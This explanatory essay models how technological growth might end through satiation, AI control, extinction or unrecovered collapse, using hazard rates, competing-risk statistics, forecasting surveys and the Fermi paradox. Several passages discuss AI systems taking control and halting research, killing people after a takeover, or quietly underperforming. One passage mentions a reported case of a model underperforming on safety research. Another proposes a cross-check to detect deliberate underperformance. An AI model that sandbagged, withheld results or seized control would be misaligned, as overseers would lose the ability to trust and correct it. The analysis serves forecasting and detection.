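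Naudé also compares economic growth to a tumour, which grows until it kills its host, and calculates that waste heat would boil the oceans in about 400 years. He shortens this to 26 years if AI raises growth to 35% a year, though his assumptions about energy use give 30. Both estimates assume that people keep using more energy on Earth long after the heat has become deadly. Unlike tumour cells, people can change course before a catastrophe, as they did when they began having fewer children after 1960.

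A weaker version of Naudé's claim is much easier to defend. The hazard rate is probably higher now than it was in 1700, because industry has given people weapons they could destroy themselves with. This argument doesn't require hard steps or a count of births.

### How earlier collapses ended

Historians have many more cases of collapse than of extinction. In 2023, the ecologist Marten Scheffer and colleagues applied survival analysis, a method used in medical research, to hundreds of premodern states. A state's risk of ending rose steeply over about its first two centuries and then levelled off. States seem to become more fragile with age, perhaps because inequality grows or they exhaust their land.

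However, the end of a state is often only a change of rulers. After the Mongols conquered Song China in 1279, people there went on printing books and making gunpowder. Even when a technology disappeared from one region, people elsewhere usually kept it. The palace states of Greece collapsed around 1200 BC, and Greeks stopped writing for roughly four centuries. Scribes in Egypt and Mesopotamia kept writing throughout, and the Greeks later adapted the Phoenician alphabet.

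Technology can also survive an enormous number of deaths. The Black Death killed between a third and a half of Europe's people in a few years, and the population took around two centuries to recover. Gutenberg was printing with movable type about a hundred years after the plague arrived, when Europe still had far fewer people than before.

Isolation makes recovery harder. Rising seas cut Tasmania off from Australia more than 10,000 years ago, and the few thousand people there later gave up bone tools and stopped eating fish. The anthropologist Joseph Henrich has suggested that the population was too small to preserve complicated skills, because each generation had too few experts to learn from. Other researchers think Tasmanians had better uses for their time. If Henrich is right, small groups scattered by a global disaster could lose much of what they knew, even if each group had enough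 food.

In *Goliath's Curse* (2025), Luke Kemp, who studies societal collapse, draws on more than 400 societies over 5,000 years. He argues that ordinary people often lived better after a collapse, because they escaped taxes and forced labour. But he expects a modern collapse to be worse, because most people can no longer feed themselves by farming and governments have nuclear weapons. Trade also connects nearly all countries, so there might be no unaffected neighbour to preserve what the others lost.

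The same survival formula can put a rough limit on the chance of worldwide collapse. People have not lost technology everywhere at once in the 5,000 years since the first states. This gives a probable upper limit of about 1 in 2,200 a year, or 4.5% a century. But for most of that time the world's regions were too separate to collapse together, so the limit may be too low for today's connected economy.

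There is little evidence on whether survivors of a global collapse would rebuild. They would probably have enough time. Going from farming to industry took about 10,000 years, and with a natural hazard rate of at most 1 in 87,000 a year, survivors would face at most an 11% risk of natural extinction over another 10,000. Resources could be a greater problem. The scientist Lewis Dartnell has pointed out that people have already used up the coal and oil that were easiest to reach, so a second industrial revolution might have to run on charcoal and water power. But survivors would start with books, improved crops and cities full of refined metal, none of which the first farmers had.

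### What experts and forecasters believe

Most published estimates for new technologies are judgements. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* describes the tournament that produced the best-known ones, held between June and October 2022. The tournament brought together experts on particular dangers and "superforecasters", people with a record of accurate predictions over a year or two. Both groups estimated the chance of extinction by 2100, and the chance of a catastrophe that kills at least a tenth of humanity within five years.

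The median expert put the chance of extinction at 6% and of catastrophe at 20%, and the median superforecaster put them at 1% and 9%. Spread evenly over 78 years, the extinction estimates are annual risks of about 1 in 1,300 and 1 in 7,800. Even the superforecasters' rate is nearly twice the almost certain upper limit on the rate of natural extinction, so both groups must think that most of the danger comes from technology.

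The experts and superforecasters disagreed most about AI. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that four months of discussion hardly changed either group's views, even though the organisers offered money for persuasive arguments. The makeup of the groups may explain part of the gap. About 42% of the experts had attended a meeting of the effective altruism movement, in which many people treat preventing extinction as a priority, compared with 9% of the superforecasters.

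Forecasters also disagree about which dangers are worst. The superforecasters put extinction from nuclear war at 0.074%, about seven times their figure for engineered diseases. In his 2020 book *The Precipice*, Toby Ord rated engineered diseases about 33 times as dangerous as nuclear war over the next century. Ord was estimating existential catastrophe, which includes unrecovered collapse, but that difference is unlikely to explain the reversed ranking.

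Estimates of such small probabilities depend heavily on how researchers ask for them. In a related survey, members of the public gave answers about a million times lower when asked for odds, such as 1 in 10,000, than when asked for a percentage. A percentage scale may lead people to pick a whole number, and the smallest one above zero is 1%. Staff at the institute expected the question format to affect the tournament's participants less, but had not tested this.

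One way to choose between the superforecasters and the experts is to compare their accuracy so far. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* (2025) covers the 38 questions resolved so far. Both groups underestimated AI progress. Superforecasters had given a 2.3% chance, and experts 8.6%, that an AI would reach gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, which it did. Both overestimated progress in climate technology. Overall, the two groups were about equally accurate, and neither the typical expert nor the typical superforecaster did better than a simple extension of current trends.

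People who answered these short-run questions accurately didn't tend towards either high or low estimates of extinction risk, so the results give little reason to prefer 6% or 1%. They do suggest that the estimates for AI are out of date. The tournament ended just before the release of ChatGPT, and if dangerous AI arrives sooner than the participants expected, people will be exposed to it for more years before 2100. Faster progress could also bring better defences, so it doesn't necessarily justify a higher estimate.

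AI researchers give answers close to those of the tournament's experts. AI Impacts' *FAQ* on its 2023 survey reports a median of 5% for extinction or permanent and severe disempowerment on most versions of the question, and 10% on one. Because the question included disempowerment, part of the 5% is for autonomous control rather than extinction. The version with the 10% median covered only disasters that happen because people cannot control AI. These can't be more likely than the broader category that includes them, which suggests that many respondents were giving rough impressions.

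Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* reports another complaint, that attention to speculative dangers distracts from harms AI already causes, such as discrimination. This is an argument about priorities and does not show that 5% is too high.

The table lists these estimates with a newer one from the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, based on a survey in May and June 2026.

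| Event | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Human extinction by 2100 | 6% | 1% |
| Catastrophe that kills a tenth of humanity, by 2100 | 20% | 9% |
| Extinction or permanent disempowerment through AI, most versions | 5% | not asked |
| AI-driven event with 50 deaths or $100 billion of damage, by 2050 | 62% | 70% |

In the 2026 survey, superforecasters were slightly more pessimistic than experts about an event that kills 50 people. Such an event is no worse than a bad train crash, so the two groups' near agreement is almost no evidence about the chance of extinction.

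In October 2026, a commission set up by the medical journal *The Lancet* named 17 catastrophic threats to health this century. Each could cause the loss of more than a billion years of healthy life over 75 years, according to CSIS's *Dr. Chris Murray, IHME*, an interview with the commission's co-chair. CNN's *Researchers warn of 17 global threats to health and humanity by 2100* reports that only nuclear conflict and the malicious use of AI carried a risk of extinction. Nuclear conflict could cause extinction through famine after smoke blocks the sunlight, and malicious use of AI could do so through biological weapons designed with AI, according to *Nuclear conflict, malicious AI use could threaten humanity’s survival by 2100* (2026). It adds that the commission considered both outcomes unlikely.

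The commission expects malicious AI to cause the loss of about 10.4 billion healthy years of life by 2100, roughly as many as obesity. This comparison is misleading for a forecast of growth because extinction, unlike obesity, would end all invention, and because the commission's total leaves out years lost after 2100. Extinction in 2060 would mean the loss of about 400 billion years of life by the end of the century. So if the 10.4 billion is an average over possible futures, it corresponds to at most about a 2.6% chance of extinction in 2060, and less if smaller disasters account for part of it. This rough conversion is uncertain because the commission's forecasters disagreed widely about AI.

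None of these surveys asked about unrecovered collapse separately. The tournament's medians imply that most catastrophes would leave survivors. The implied chance of such a catastrophe is about 8% for the superforecasters and 14% for the experts. If one in twenty of these catastrophes ended technological civilisation for good, the chance of unrecovered collapse would be 0.4% or 0.7%. On the superforecasters' figures, unrecovered collapse would be as likely as extinction only if that share were about one in eight. That seems high, since the category includes disasters no deadlier than the Black Death.

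### How much risk growth is worth

The danger also depends on how much risk people decide to take. In the calculation from Jones's *The A.I. Dilemma* described earlier, people weighed extinction only against higher consumption, and those with bounded utility soon stopped taking that risk. The result changes when Jones considers an AI that also helps people live longer.

Suppose each person has a 1% chance of dying each year and discounts the future by another 1%. The years ahead are then worth $1/0.02 = 50$ years of life today. If AI cut the death rate to 0.5%, they would be worth $1/0.015$, or about 67. A person who cared only about the value of their own remaining years should accept a one-off extinction risk of up to 25% to get the AI, even with no gain in consumption. In Jones's fuller model, the acceptable risk is also around this size. It is this high because people are going to die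 anyway, and from a selfish point of view it makes little difference whether they die of old age or together with everyone else.

This calculation leaves out people who are not yet born. Suppose waiting ten years would cut the extinction risk from 10% to 5%. Waiting is worth only about 2% more than going ahead for people alive now, because some of them would die before the AI arrived, but for future generations it halves the risk with almost no downside. A society run by self-interested voters might therefore take far more risk than one that valued its descendants, even if both agreed on the probabilities.

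Jones treats stopping as safe, but Leopold Aschenbrenner and Philip Trammell point out in *Existential Risk and Growth* that it may not be, because nuclear weapons would remain dangerous even if nobody invented anything else. In their model, the hazard rate depends on the level of technology, and faster growth shortens the time spent at each dangerous level.

In the next table, technology must double three times before people are safe. The middle column uses a hazard rate of 0.2% a year until then, and the last column uses a 7% risk for each doubling, however long it takes.

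| Growth of technology | Years until safe | Total risk if danger depends on time | Total risk if danger comes from each doubling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | never | 100% eventually | 0% |
| 1% | 209 | 34% | 20% |
| 2% | 105 | 19% | 20% |
| 4% | 53 | 10% | 20% |

If the danger comes from existing weapons, faster technological growth reduces the risk and stagnation is the worst choice. The speed of growth makes no difference to danger that comes from the act of inventing, which only a complete halt avoids.

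Aschenbrenner and Trammell add that people should spend more on safety as they get richer, much as Jones argued in *Life and Growth*. The hazard rate could then rise as dangerous technologies appear and later fall as people spend more to control them. Humanity's chance of survival need not approach zero if the yearly chance of nuclear war keeps shrinking fast enough, although Naudé writes that it does as long as the yearly chance is above zero. With a constant hazard rate of 0.1% a year, almost no civilisation would last 10,000 years. If the rate starts at 0.1% and halves every 50 years, the total risk over all future time is about 7%.

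The argument for speed depends on governments using their wealth sensibly and safety work keeping up. Some of that work takes the same amount of time whatever the growth rate. If regulators need 20 years to learn how to control a new technology, 4% growth brings more than twice as much new technology in that time as 2% growth does. Competing companies and countries may also spend too little on safety, because each bears only part of the harm from a disaster. Both problems are especially serious for AI, where much of the danger comes from building the new systems and developers release new models every few months.

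## Combining the endings into one forecast

Forecasters cannot add up separate estimates of the chances of satisfied wants, control by AI and extinction, because whichever ending comes first can prevent or hasten the others. A single total would also combine futures with far more technology than today and futures with none. It therefore helps to start with how each ending affects the growth curve.

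### The curve after each ending

| Ending | Growth curve | Could growth restart? |
|---|---|---|
| Satiation | slow bend, then a level that holds | yes, if new goods or driven people revive research |
| Control that halts technology | bend or sudden stop at a level the AI chooses | only if the AI changes course or people regain control |
| Control that favours technology | continued or faster growth | growth has not stopped |
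| Extinction | drop to zero | no, unless AI systems carry on |
| Unrecovered collapse | drop to a low level | no, by definition |

Satiation bends the growth curve gradually because people lose interest in different goods at different times. An AI in control could stop research everywhere on the same day, which would bend the curve abruptly. Lock-in would make that stop very hard to reverse.

It also matters whether growth stops at a certain level or on a certain date. *Long-Term Trajectories of Human Civilization* (Baum, Armstrong and colleagues, 2019) describes four paths for a civilisation that starts by growing exponentially. It can grow for ever, stop at a fixed size, stop at a fixed date, or crash at a fixed date. A delay in growth causes a lasting loss on every path except the one that stops at a fixed size.

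At 2% growth, for example, technology reaches 100 times today's level in about 230 years. If growth stops at that level, a 50-year interruption only delays the plateau to year 280. If growth stops in year 230 whatever the level, the same interruption leaves technology permanently at 37 times today's level. Satiation is closer to stopping at a fixed level, because people stop when they have enough. An AI that freezes technology when it takes over is closer to stopping at a fixed date, although slower growth might also delay the takeover.

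### Bostrom's scenarios and Baum's trajectories

Two well-known classifications sort futures by how far civilisation gets rather than by why growth stops. Bostrom (2009), in *The Future of Humanity*, describes extinction, recurrent collapse, plateau and posthumanity, meaning a radical change in the human condition such as enormously longer lives or a far larger population. Baum and colleagues distinguish status quo trajectories, catastrophes, technological transformations and astronomical trajectories, in which civilisation spreads beyond the Earth.

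| Ending | Bostrom | Baum and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Satiation near today's level | plateau | status quo |
| Satiation after people defeat ageing | posthumanity | technological transformation |
| Control by AI | plateau or posthumanity | technological transformation, perhaps astronomical |
| Extinction | extinction | catastrophe |
| Collapse | recurrent collapse, if it repeats | catastrophe |

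The second row is the easiest to misread, because a low probability for Bostrom's plateau does not imply a low probability for satiation. Bostrom's plateau lies below the posthuman level. De Grey's satisfied society has defeated ageing, and Bostrom calculates that someone who kept the death rate of a 20-year-old would live about a thousand years on average. That society would therefore count as posthuman even if it never invented anything again.

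Bostrom's objections to a plateau still apply to the endings. For people to give up technological development for good, something must make them unwilling to continue. The decision must hold in every country and every underground movement, and last for tens of thousands of years. Whatever achieves all this must also not transform the human condition. Satiation would explain the unwillingness, but it would not stop a driven minority. An AI controller could stop the minority and last a long time, but a world under its surveillance might no longer count as human in Bostrom's sense.

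The two classifications imply very different chances of unrecovered collapse. Bostrom finds it hard to think of a plausible collapse that people survive but never recover from. In a tentative sketch, Baum and colleagues expect survivors to recover farming in most cases, but think industry, once lost, might be about as likely to stay lost as to return. Industry developed independently only once, in Britain, and perhaps only because many favourable conditions coincided. Survivors might also have only a few thousand years of suitable climate between ice ages to rebuild it. If the chance of a disaster that destroys industry is 2%, the chance of unrecovered collapse is about 1% on Baum and colleagues' view and close to zero on Bostrom's.

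Recurrent collapse doesn't match any of the three endings, because growth restarts after each collapse. It would need a cause strong enough to bring down every advanced civilisation but too weak to kill everyone. Bostrom points out that if each cycle has some chance of ending in extinction or a permanent escape from the cycle, the pattern will eventually break, unless that chance shrinks fast enough. The scenario therefore deserves less weight in longer-range forecasts.

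Baum and colleagues also count a civilisation led by machines that people built as human civilisation. Under this definition, human civilisation would continue if AI systems killed everyone and kept building.

### Competing risks

Medical statisticians often study patients who face several possible endings. *Introduction to the Analysis of Survival Data* (Austin, Lee and Fine, 2016) defines a competing risk as an event that prevents the event of interest from happening. Its example uses patients admitted to Ontario hospitals for heart failure, and the event of interest is death from cardiovascular disease within five years of admission. The standard method treats patients who died of other causes as if they had dropped out of the study, and it gives a risk of 43.0%. This is higher than the correct figure of 36.8%, because someone who has died of cancer can no longer die of heart disease.

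Allignol, Schumacher and colleagues (2011), in *Understanding competing risks*, explain the calculation as a simulation in two steps. The hazard rates added together determine when something happens. Each hazard's share of the total at that moment is then the probability that it was the cause. Suppose the annual hazards for satiation, control and extinction are constant at $h_s$, $h_c$ and $h_e$, with total $h$. The chance of no ending by year $t$ is then $e^{-ht}$, as in the survival formula for a single danger, and the chance that satiation has come first is

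$$P(\text{satiation first}) = \frac{h_s}{h}\left(1 - e^{-ht}\right).$$

The other two have the same form.

The hazards in the next table are illustrative and not estimates. To keep the example short, it leaves out unrecovered collapse.

| First ending within 100 years | Annual hazard | Chance | Chance if AI control is impossible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Satiation | 0.1% | 7.9% | 9.1% |
| Control | 0.3% | 23.6% | 0% |
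| Extinction | 0.1% | 7.9% | 9.1% |
| None of these | | 61% | 82% |

Calculating the chance of each ending as if the others could not happen gives 9.5%, 25.9% and 9.5%. These add up to 45%, but the chance of at least one ending is 39%. Removing the control hazard makes satiation and extinction more likely, even though their own hazards stay the same, because control can no longer happen before them.

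A shortage of ideas could still stop technological growth, so the 61% is not the chance that growth continues. Only part of the 23.6% counts as flattening. If a quarter of AI controllers would halt technology, control by AI contributes 5.9 percentage points, and the chance that one of the three endings flattens growth is about 22%.

### Endings that are not final

The table covers only the first ending, but a satisfied society can still go extinct later. This omission matters more over longer periods. Over 1,000 years, the chance that extinction comes first is about 20%. If the extinction hazard stays at 0.1% a year under satiation and AI control as well, the chance that people go extinct at some point in those 1,000 years is 63%. A reader who wants to know whether anyone will be alive needs the second figure.

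A more complete forecast would model civilisation as moving through a chain of states. *Phase-type models for competing risks, with emphasis on identifiability issues* (Lindqvist, 2022) uses chains in which each risk is an absorbing state, one that nothing leaves. Of the three endings, only extinction is certain to be absorbing, so the forecast would also need the rates at which growth restarts after satisfied wants or control by AI.

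For example, suppose a satiated society has a 1% chance each year of starting to invent again. The chance that satiation comes first within the century is still 7.9%, but the chance that it comes first and still holds in year 100 is only about 5%. In the remaining 3% or so, the plateau would have been temporary.

### Hazards that change over time

There is little reason to expect constant hazards, though they make the arithmetic easy. The danger of losing control to AI might fall mostly in the next few decades, while satiation probably requires much more growth. When hazards vary, the forecaster adds them up year by year. The next table changes the timing of the control hazard but keeps its total for the century the same.

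| Control hazard | Any ending by year 20 | Control first by year 100 | Satiation or extinction first, each | No ending by year 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5% a year in the first 20 years | 29% | 25.4% | 7.0% | 61% |
| 0.3% a year throughout | 10% | 23.6% | 7.9% | 61% |
| 1.5% a year in the last 20 years | 4% | 21.7% | 8.8% | 61% |

The timing has a large effect on the forecast for the next 20 years, the period most people plan for, and a modest effect on which ending comes first. It doesn't affect the chance of getting through the whole century.

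Some AI forecasts concentrate the danger even more. Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, models a period of 18 months in which AI goes from automating software engineering to outperforming top experts at nearly all cognitive work. He adopts a judgement by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, that this period would carry a 75% chance of catastrophe at full speed. That corresponds to a cumulative hazard of

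$$-\ln(1 - 0.75) \approx 1.39,$$

or about 7.7% a month. Spread evenly over a century, the same total would be 1.4% a year, and the first 18 months would carry a risk of only about 2%.

Like Aschenbrenner and Trammell, Gan separates danger that builds up over time from danger that comes with each advance. A forecaster who expects growth to speed up therefore has to decide which kind each hazard is.

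At 30% a year, output grows as much in under eight years as it does in a century at 2%. If a hazard comes entirely from new inventions, people would face a century's worth of that risk in those eight years. Their wants might also be satisfied sooner. But the yearly chance of an accidental nuclear war need not change, so explosive growth would not raise every yearly risk by the same factor.

### Endings that depend on one another

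The column without AI control is based on the assumption that removing one hazard leaves the others unchanged, which is unlikely if AI also causes some of the extinction risk. If half of the extinction hazard comes from AI, a permanent and effective ban on advanced AI would remove the control hazard and also halve the extinction hazard, to 0.05% a year. The chance of extinction within the century would then fall from today's 7.9% to 4.6%, rather than rise to 9.1% as it does in the column without AI control.

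Once one ending has happened, it can also change the risk of another. *The Economics of p(doom)* (Growiec and Prettner, 2025) describes futures in which AI takes over and people die out immediately, and others in which extinction comes later. The AI might act against people only after it learns something new or gains a new ability, or a risk that had been building unnoticed might cause a disaster. An AI that took control and protected people could instead prevent wars and engineered diseases.

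The next table shows the chance that people go extinct within the next 100 years under the original hazards, assuming that the AI never loses control after gaining it and that a satiated society still has a 0.1% extinction hazard.

| Extinction hazard under AI control | Chance of extinction within 100 years |
|---|---|
| 0% (the AI prevents extinction) | 8.3% |
| 0.1% a year (no change) | 9.5% |
| 1% a year (the AI is dangerous) | 17.6% |

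All three rows have the same 7.9% chance that extinction comes first. A forecast of which ending comes first therefore cannot show whether an AI is protective or likely to kill everyone later.

Satisfied people might also accept less risk, as richer societies do in *Life and Growth*. In the example, halving the extinction hazard after satiation lowers the century's extinction risk by only about 0.2 percentage points, because few futures reach satiation early enough for the lower hazard to matter much. The effect would be much larger if people became more cautious long before they were satisfied.

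Uncertainty about growth links all the endings. Suppose there is a 20% chance of explosive growth, which brings a total hazard of 2.1% a year, and an 80% chance of ordinary growth, which brings 0.1%. The average hazard is still 0.5% a year, as in the first example. But the chance of no ending in 100 years is 12% with explosive growth and 90% with ordinary growth, which averages to 75% instead of 61%.

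The 61% was too low because a hazard applies only to futures in which nothing has happened yet. Most of the dangerous futures end early, so those that remain are mostly safe. By year 100, the average hazard among the remaining futures has fallen to about 0.17% a year, although the hazard within each future never changed. Beyersmann, Schmoor and Schumacher (2025), in *Hazards Constitute Key Quantities for Analyzing, Interpreting and Understanding Time‐to‐Event Data*, discuss the same effect in medical trials and recommend routinely converting hazards into probabilities. A forecaster should do this conversion separately for each kind of future before averaging the probabilities.

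Records of which ending came first cannot show how strongly the endings depend on one another. Tsiatis (1975), in *A nonidentifiability aspect of the problem of competing risks*, proved that data on when and from what cause each subject died cannot show how long subjects would have survived if only one cause existed, unless the causes are independent. The data cannot confirm that independence either. So even if forecasters knew the date and type of the first ending for a thousand civilisations, they could not calculate from those records alone how many would have gone extinct if AI had never taken over. They have to justify any dependence they assume by explaining how the endings work, for instance by asking which causes of extinction require advanced AI.

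### Common errors

Forecasting by extending a single curve is an old mistake. In the 1900s, the historian Henry Adams extrapolated from the doubling of coal extraction to a "Law of Acceleration" and then applied it to thought. Fisher and Severini recount that he predicted progress would become a straight line to infinity by 2025 at the latest. Such a forecast leaves out the probability that growth will end. A fitted curve is still useful for describing growth until an ending occurs. With the illustrative hazards, it would have a 61% chance of still applying after 100 years and an 8% chance after 500.

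The average of several possible futures may not resemble any of them. For example, a forecast might give a 90% chance that output grows 2% a year for a century, a 9% chance of extinction, and a 1% chance that output grows 10% a year. Output would end at about 7 times today's level in the first case, zero in the second, and nearly 14,000 times today's level in the third. The average is 144 times today's level, equivalent to steady growth of about 5% a year, and almost all of it comes from the 1% chance. The median, 7 times, is a better guide to the most likely future but doesn't show the risk of extinction. Listing the three outcomes with their probabilities avoids both problems.

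Double counting is especially easy with AI because writers define catastrophe differently. In Gan's model, catastrophe is an irreversible loss of human control. Growiec and Prettner use "existential risk" for both extinction and futures in which people survive but are permanently trapped in a much worse state. They note that "p(doom)", a popular term for a person's estimate of the danger, typically refers to extinction this century.

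A forecaster might give AI a 10% chance of taking control, including a 4% chance that it takes control and then kills everyone. Other causes of extinction add 2%, so the chance of either ending is 12%. Entering 10% under control and 6% under extinction gives 16%, because the 4% is counted twice. Writing out each future as a sequence of events reveals the mistake, since the same sequence appears under both headings. If the forecast is about which ending comes first, a takeover followed years later by extinction belongs under control.

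Guesses can also look like measurements once they are in a formula. Bostrom lists three estimates by authors who had studied the danger. The philosopher John Leslie gave humanity a 30% chance of dying out within five centuries, equivalent to a constant hazard of about 0.07% a year. The astronomer Martin Rees put the chance of surviving this century at no better than 50%, which implies a hazard of at least 0.7% a year, but he was writing about the survival of our present civilisation, so his figure also covers collapse. Bostrom thought it misguided to put the chance of existential disaster below 25%, but he set no time limit, so his figure has no annual equivalent. He adds that people who think the danger is severe may be more likely to write books about it.

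Similarly, counting scenarios doesn't show how likely each ending is. In *Projections of Earth's technosphere*, Haqq-Misra, Profitiliotis and Kopparapu (2024) developed ten possible futures for the next 1,000 years to help astronomers decide what signs of technology to look for on other planets. Growth continues in four of them, stops at a stable level in three, gives way to a stable collapsed state in two, and alternates with collapse in one. Haqq-Misra and colleagues assigned no probabilities to these futures, so four out of ten doesn't mean a 40% chance that growth continues. They also left out extinction, because they wanted examples of working civilisations.

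A guess presented as a measurement often has too many digits and no range. The 7.9% in the example has two digits only because the formula produced them. If all three hazards could be three times higher or lower, the chance of avoiding all the endings through the century could range from 22% to 85%.

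## Telling from the data which ending is under way

Growth could fall from 2% to 0.5% a year because people want less, because new ideas are harder to find, because AI systems hold research back, or because society is starting to break down. The growth curve might look the same in all four cases. To tell them apart, a forecaster has to look at how much research people pay for, what it achieves, who rejects projects, and what is happening outside research.

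### Signs that separate the explanations

| Explanation | What to look for | Series to measure | How it could mislead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Satiation | research is cheap and possible, but fewer people will pay for it | research spending as a share of output, with researchers' pay | a recession or a government budget cut lowers both |
| Shortage of ideas | effort rises while results fall | researchers needed for each doubling of a chip's transistors | progress may have moved to a quality nobody measures |
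| Control by AI | AI systems grow more capable but refuse projects or withhold results | share of feasible projects that AI systems decline, with their test scores | managers may have ordered the refusals |
| Approaching collapse | losses spread across many systems at once | number of countries where harvests, electricity supply and life expectancy all fall | a pandemic causes similar losses, then passes |

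We need two data series to read most of these signs. For example, the number of researchers falls both when customers stop wanting new products and when there are too few people to hire, but employers can pay researchers less in the first case and have to pay them more in the second. Flat Engel curves are no substitute for the research figures, because households that stop spending more on one good as their income rises usually spend more on another.

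Corbet gives several signs that technology is already slowing. Papers and patents have become less "disruptive", and both chips and the combined speed of the world's 500 fastest listed supercomputers are improving more slowly. These all measure results, so they cannot show whether people tried harder or lost interest. The supercomputer list also omits many of the largest AI data centres.

Control by AI is the hardest explanation to test, because AI systems would produce much of the data. Open refusals are easy to count, unlike quiet underperformance such as that of OpenAI's model on safety research. Even an open refusal counts as autonomous control only if people cannot overrule it.

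In a collapse, the number of systems that fail together matters more than the size of any one loss. A country with a bad harvest can import food if its ports and power stations still work. Covid-19 lowered life expectancy in most countries, but life expectancy soon recovered, so to identify a collapse, a forecaster would need to see losses that continue and spread.

### A slowdown worked through the table

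Suppose technology grows 1% a year until 2050, but only 0.4% a year by 2070. Over those 20 years, the number of human researchers falls from 10 million to 8 million.

Research productivity in the United States was already falling fast enough to drop by almost two-thirds in 20 years, and employers used to make up for this by hiring more researchers. The halving of growth per researcher suggests a shortage of ideas, but the forecaster still has to explain why employers had only 8 million researchers in 2070, when they would have needed 20 million to keep growth at 1%.

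If employers had wanted 20 million researchers and been unable to find them, researchers' pay would have risen. If pay instead fell from 1.5 to 1.2 times the average wage, that would suggest that people's wants were satisfied, but wouldn't be enough to show that they were.

Researchers' pay would also fall if AI had taken over much of their work. If spending on AI for research has risen by far more than spending on researchers' salaries has fallen, people are spending much more on research overall, so satiation is unlikely. In that case, either ideas have become much harder to find or the AI systems are holding back.

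To separate these two possibilities, the forecaster could collect projects that the main AI systems reported as failures and give them to independent teams with AI from other developers. Some second attempts succeed by luck, so the main systems should also retry projects at which the independent teams failed. If each side completes about 5% of the other's failed projects, the projects are probably hard. If the independent teams complete 40% of the main systems' failures and the main systems complete only 5% of theirs, the main systems are either deliberately underperforming or badly suited to the work. The test would fail if all the AI systems had learned to avoid the same projects.

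If harvests, electricity supply and life expectancy are still rising in nearly every country, a gradual collapse is unlikely. A sudden one is still possible, because a nuclear war or an engineered disease might come without any earlier decline in these measures.

### The Fermi paradox

Nobody can check a forecast like this against earlier cases, because ours is the only technological civilisation we know of. Astronomers have found none on other planets, although the galaxy has so many stars that civilisations seem likely to have arisen around some of them. This puzzle is now called the Fermi paradox, after the physicist Enrico Fermi, who asked his colleagues at Los Alamos in 1950, "Where are they?"

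The galaxy's age makes the silence more surprising. The galaxy is about 100,000 light years across, so a probe travelling at 1% of the speed of light could cross it in 10 million years, roughly a thousandth of its age. Ivliev (2026) calculates in *Autonomous AI-Cosmoindustry and the Quiet Expansion Filter* that a 10-kilogram probe would need about 12.5 gigawatt-hours to reach that speed, which a large power station produces in about half a day. If probes could build copies of themselves from local materials, a single civilisation could eventually reach most stars.

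*The Great Filter* (Hanson, 1998) lists nine steps from a suitable star system to a civilisation that spreads across the universe. They include the first self-copying molecules, complex cells, sexual reproduction and tool-using animals with large brains. People have reached the eighth step. Since nobody appears to have completed the ninth, at least one step must be extremely improbable. Hanson calls this obstacle the Great Filter.

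If the filter is one of the early steps, we may already have passed it. If it still lies ahead, something stops nearly every civilisation at about our stage or later, and at least one ending is much more likely than it seems. Hanson thinks evidence of alien life would probably be bad news, because it would suggest that the early steps are easier and that more of the filter lies ahead.

### How each ending would explain the silence

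Self-destruction could explain the silence only if it were almost certain for every civilisation. Suppose 10,000 civilisations have arisen in the galaxy. If 99% of them destroyed themselves, 100 would be left, and one is enough to settle the galaxy. For an even chance that none survived, each would need a 99.993% chance of destroying itself.

For extinction to explain the silence, it would also have to stop a civilisation's machines. *The Case for Technosignatures* (Wright, Haqq-Misra and colleagues, 2022) points out that technology can outlast its makers and that self-copying machines could spread without them. An AI that killed its makers would therefore explain the silence only if it either died out or never spread. Survivors of a lesser catastrophe might also rebuild, perhaps quickly by astronomical standards.

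AI systems in control might have reasons not to expand into space. Ivliev describes a 2026 article by Sergey Popov, which suggests that rational AI would see little point in expansion if the main motives were prestige and romance. Ivliev replies that AI would still have practical motives, such as studying other planets and keeping copies of its civilisation's knowledge safe from a disaster at home. It could do this with small probes that are hard to see.

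Ivliev still expects that an old civilisation of this kind would have left some trace near the Sun, and concludes that probably none arose within reach. But Corbet notes that there have been few direct searches for alien objects on the Moon or Mars, so the lack of known traces is weak evidence.

In *Runaway consumerism explains the Fermi Paradox* (2006), the evolutionary psychologist Geoffrey Miller offers satisfaction as the explanation, suggesting that aliens "just get addicted to computer games". Evolution gives animals a taste for things that used to help them survive and reproduce, such as sweet food and attractive mates. Technology can supply the pleasure without the benefit, and it improves faster than animals can evolve resistance to it. Most intelligent species then spend more on pleasure and less on their children, and gradually die out.

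Miller cites the companies with the most patents in 2005 as evidence that people are already turning inward, since they included Sony, Canon and Samsung but not Boeing or Toyota. This ranking is a poor measure of satiation because it also included Hitachi and Toshiba, which also built equipment for nuclear power stations, and because an electronic device can contain thousands of separately patentable parts.

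Miller also concedes that some families would resist these pleasures and inherit the Earth. This weakens his explanation, because their descendants would have millions of years to settle the galaxy. In the earlier example, a driven minority grew from 1% of the population to a majority in about 340 years. Hanson similarly objects that a few would-be colonists are enough, even if everyone else is content. He adds that people absorbed in virtual worlds would still want more matter and energy for their computers.

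A civilisation might also give up growth on purpose. Haqq-Misra and Baum (2009), in *The Sustainability Solution to the Fermi Paradox*, suggest that the silence could mean that exponential growth is not sustainable. Wong and Bartlett (2022), in *Asymptotic burnout and homeostatic awakening*, propose a mechanism based on research about cities. When a city's population doubles, its output, patents and crime all more than double. If a whole civilisation behaves in this way, its growth is hyperbolic, and it will collapse unless a major innovation resets the process. The time between these resets is roughly

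$$t_{\text{cycle}} \propto \frac{1}{N^{\beta-1}},$$

where $N$ is the population after the last reset and $\beta$ is about 1.2 for some measures of modern cities. Each tenfold rise in population therefore shortens the interval by about 37%. Eventually the next crisis arrives before people can produce the innovation they need, and the civilisation burns out.

Shorter and shorter intervals between crises could be another warning sign, but a weak one. World population has grown about tenfold since the late eighteenth century, so the interval should have shortened by only about a third, which would be hard to detect in a handful of crises.

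Wong and Bartlett think some civilisations might see the danger in time and choose stability over growth, which they call a homeostatic awakening. Their small-scale precedents include the ban on chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, the moratorium on whaling and the reduction of the world's nuclear warheads from more than 70,000 to fewer than 14,000. But in each case people restricted one harmful thing while the rest of the economy kept growing. Choosing stability also differs from satiation, because people might still want more but fear the consequences.

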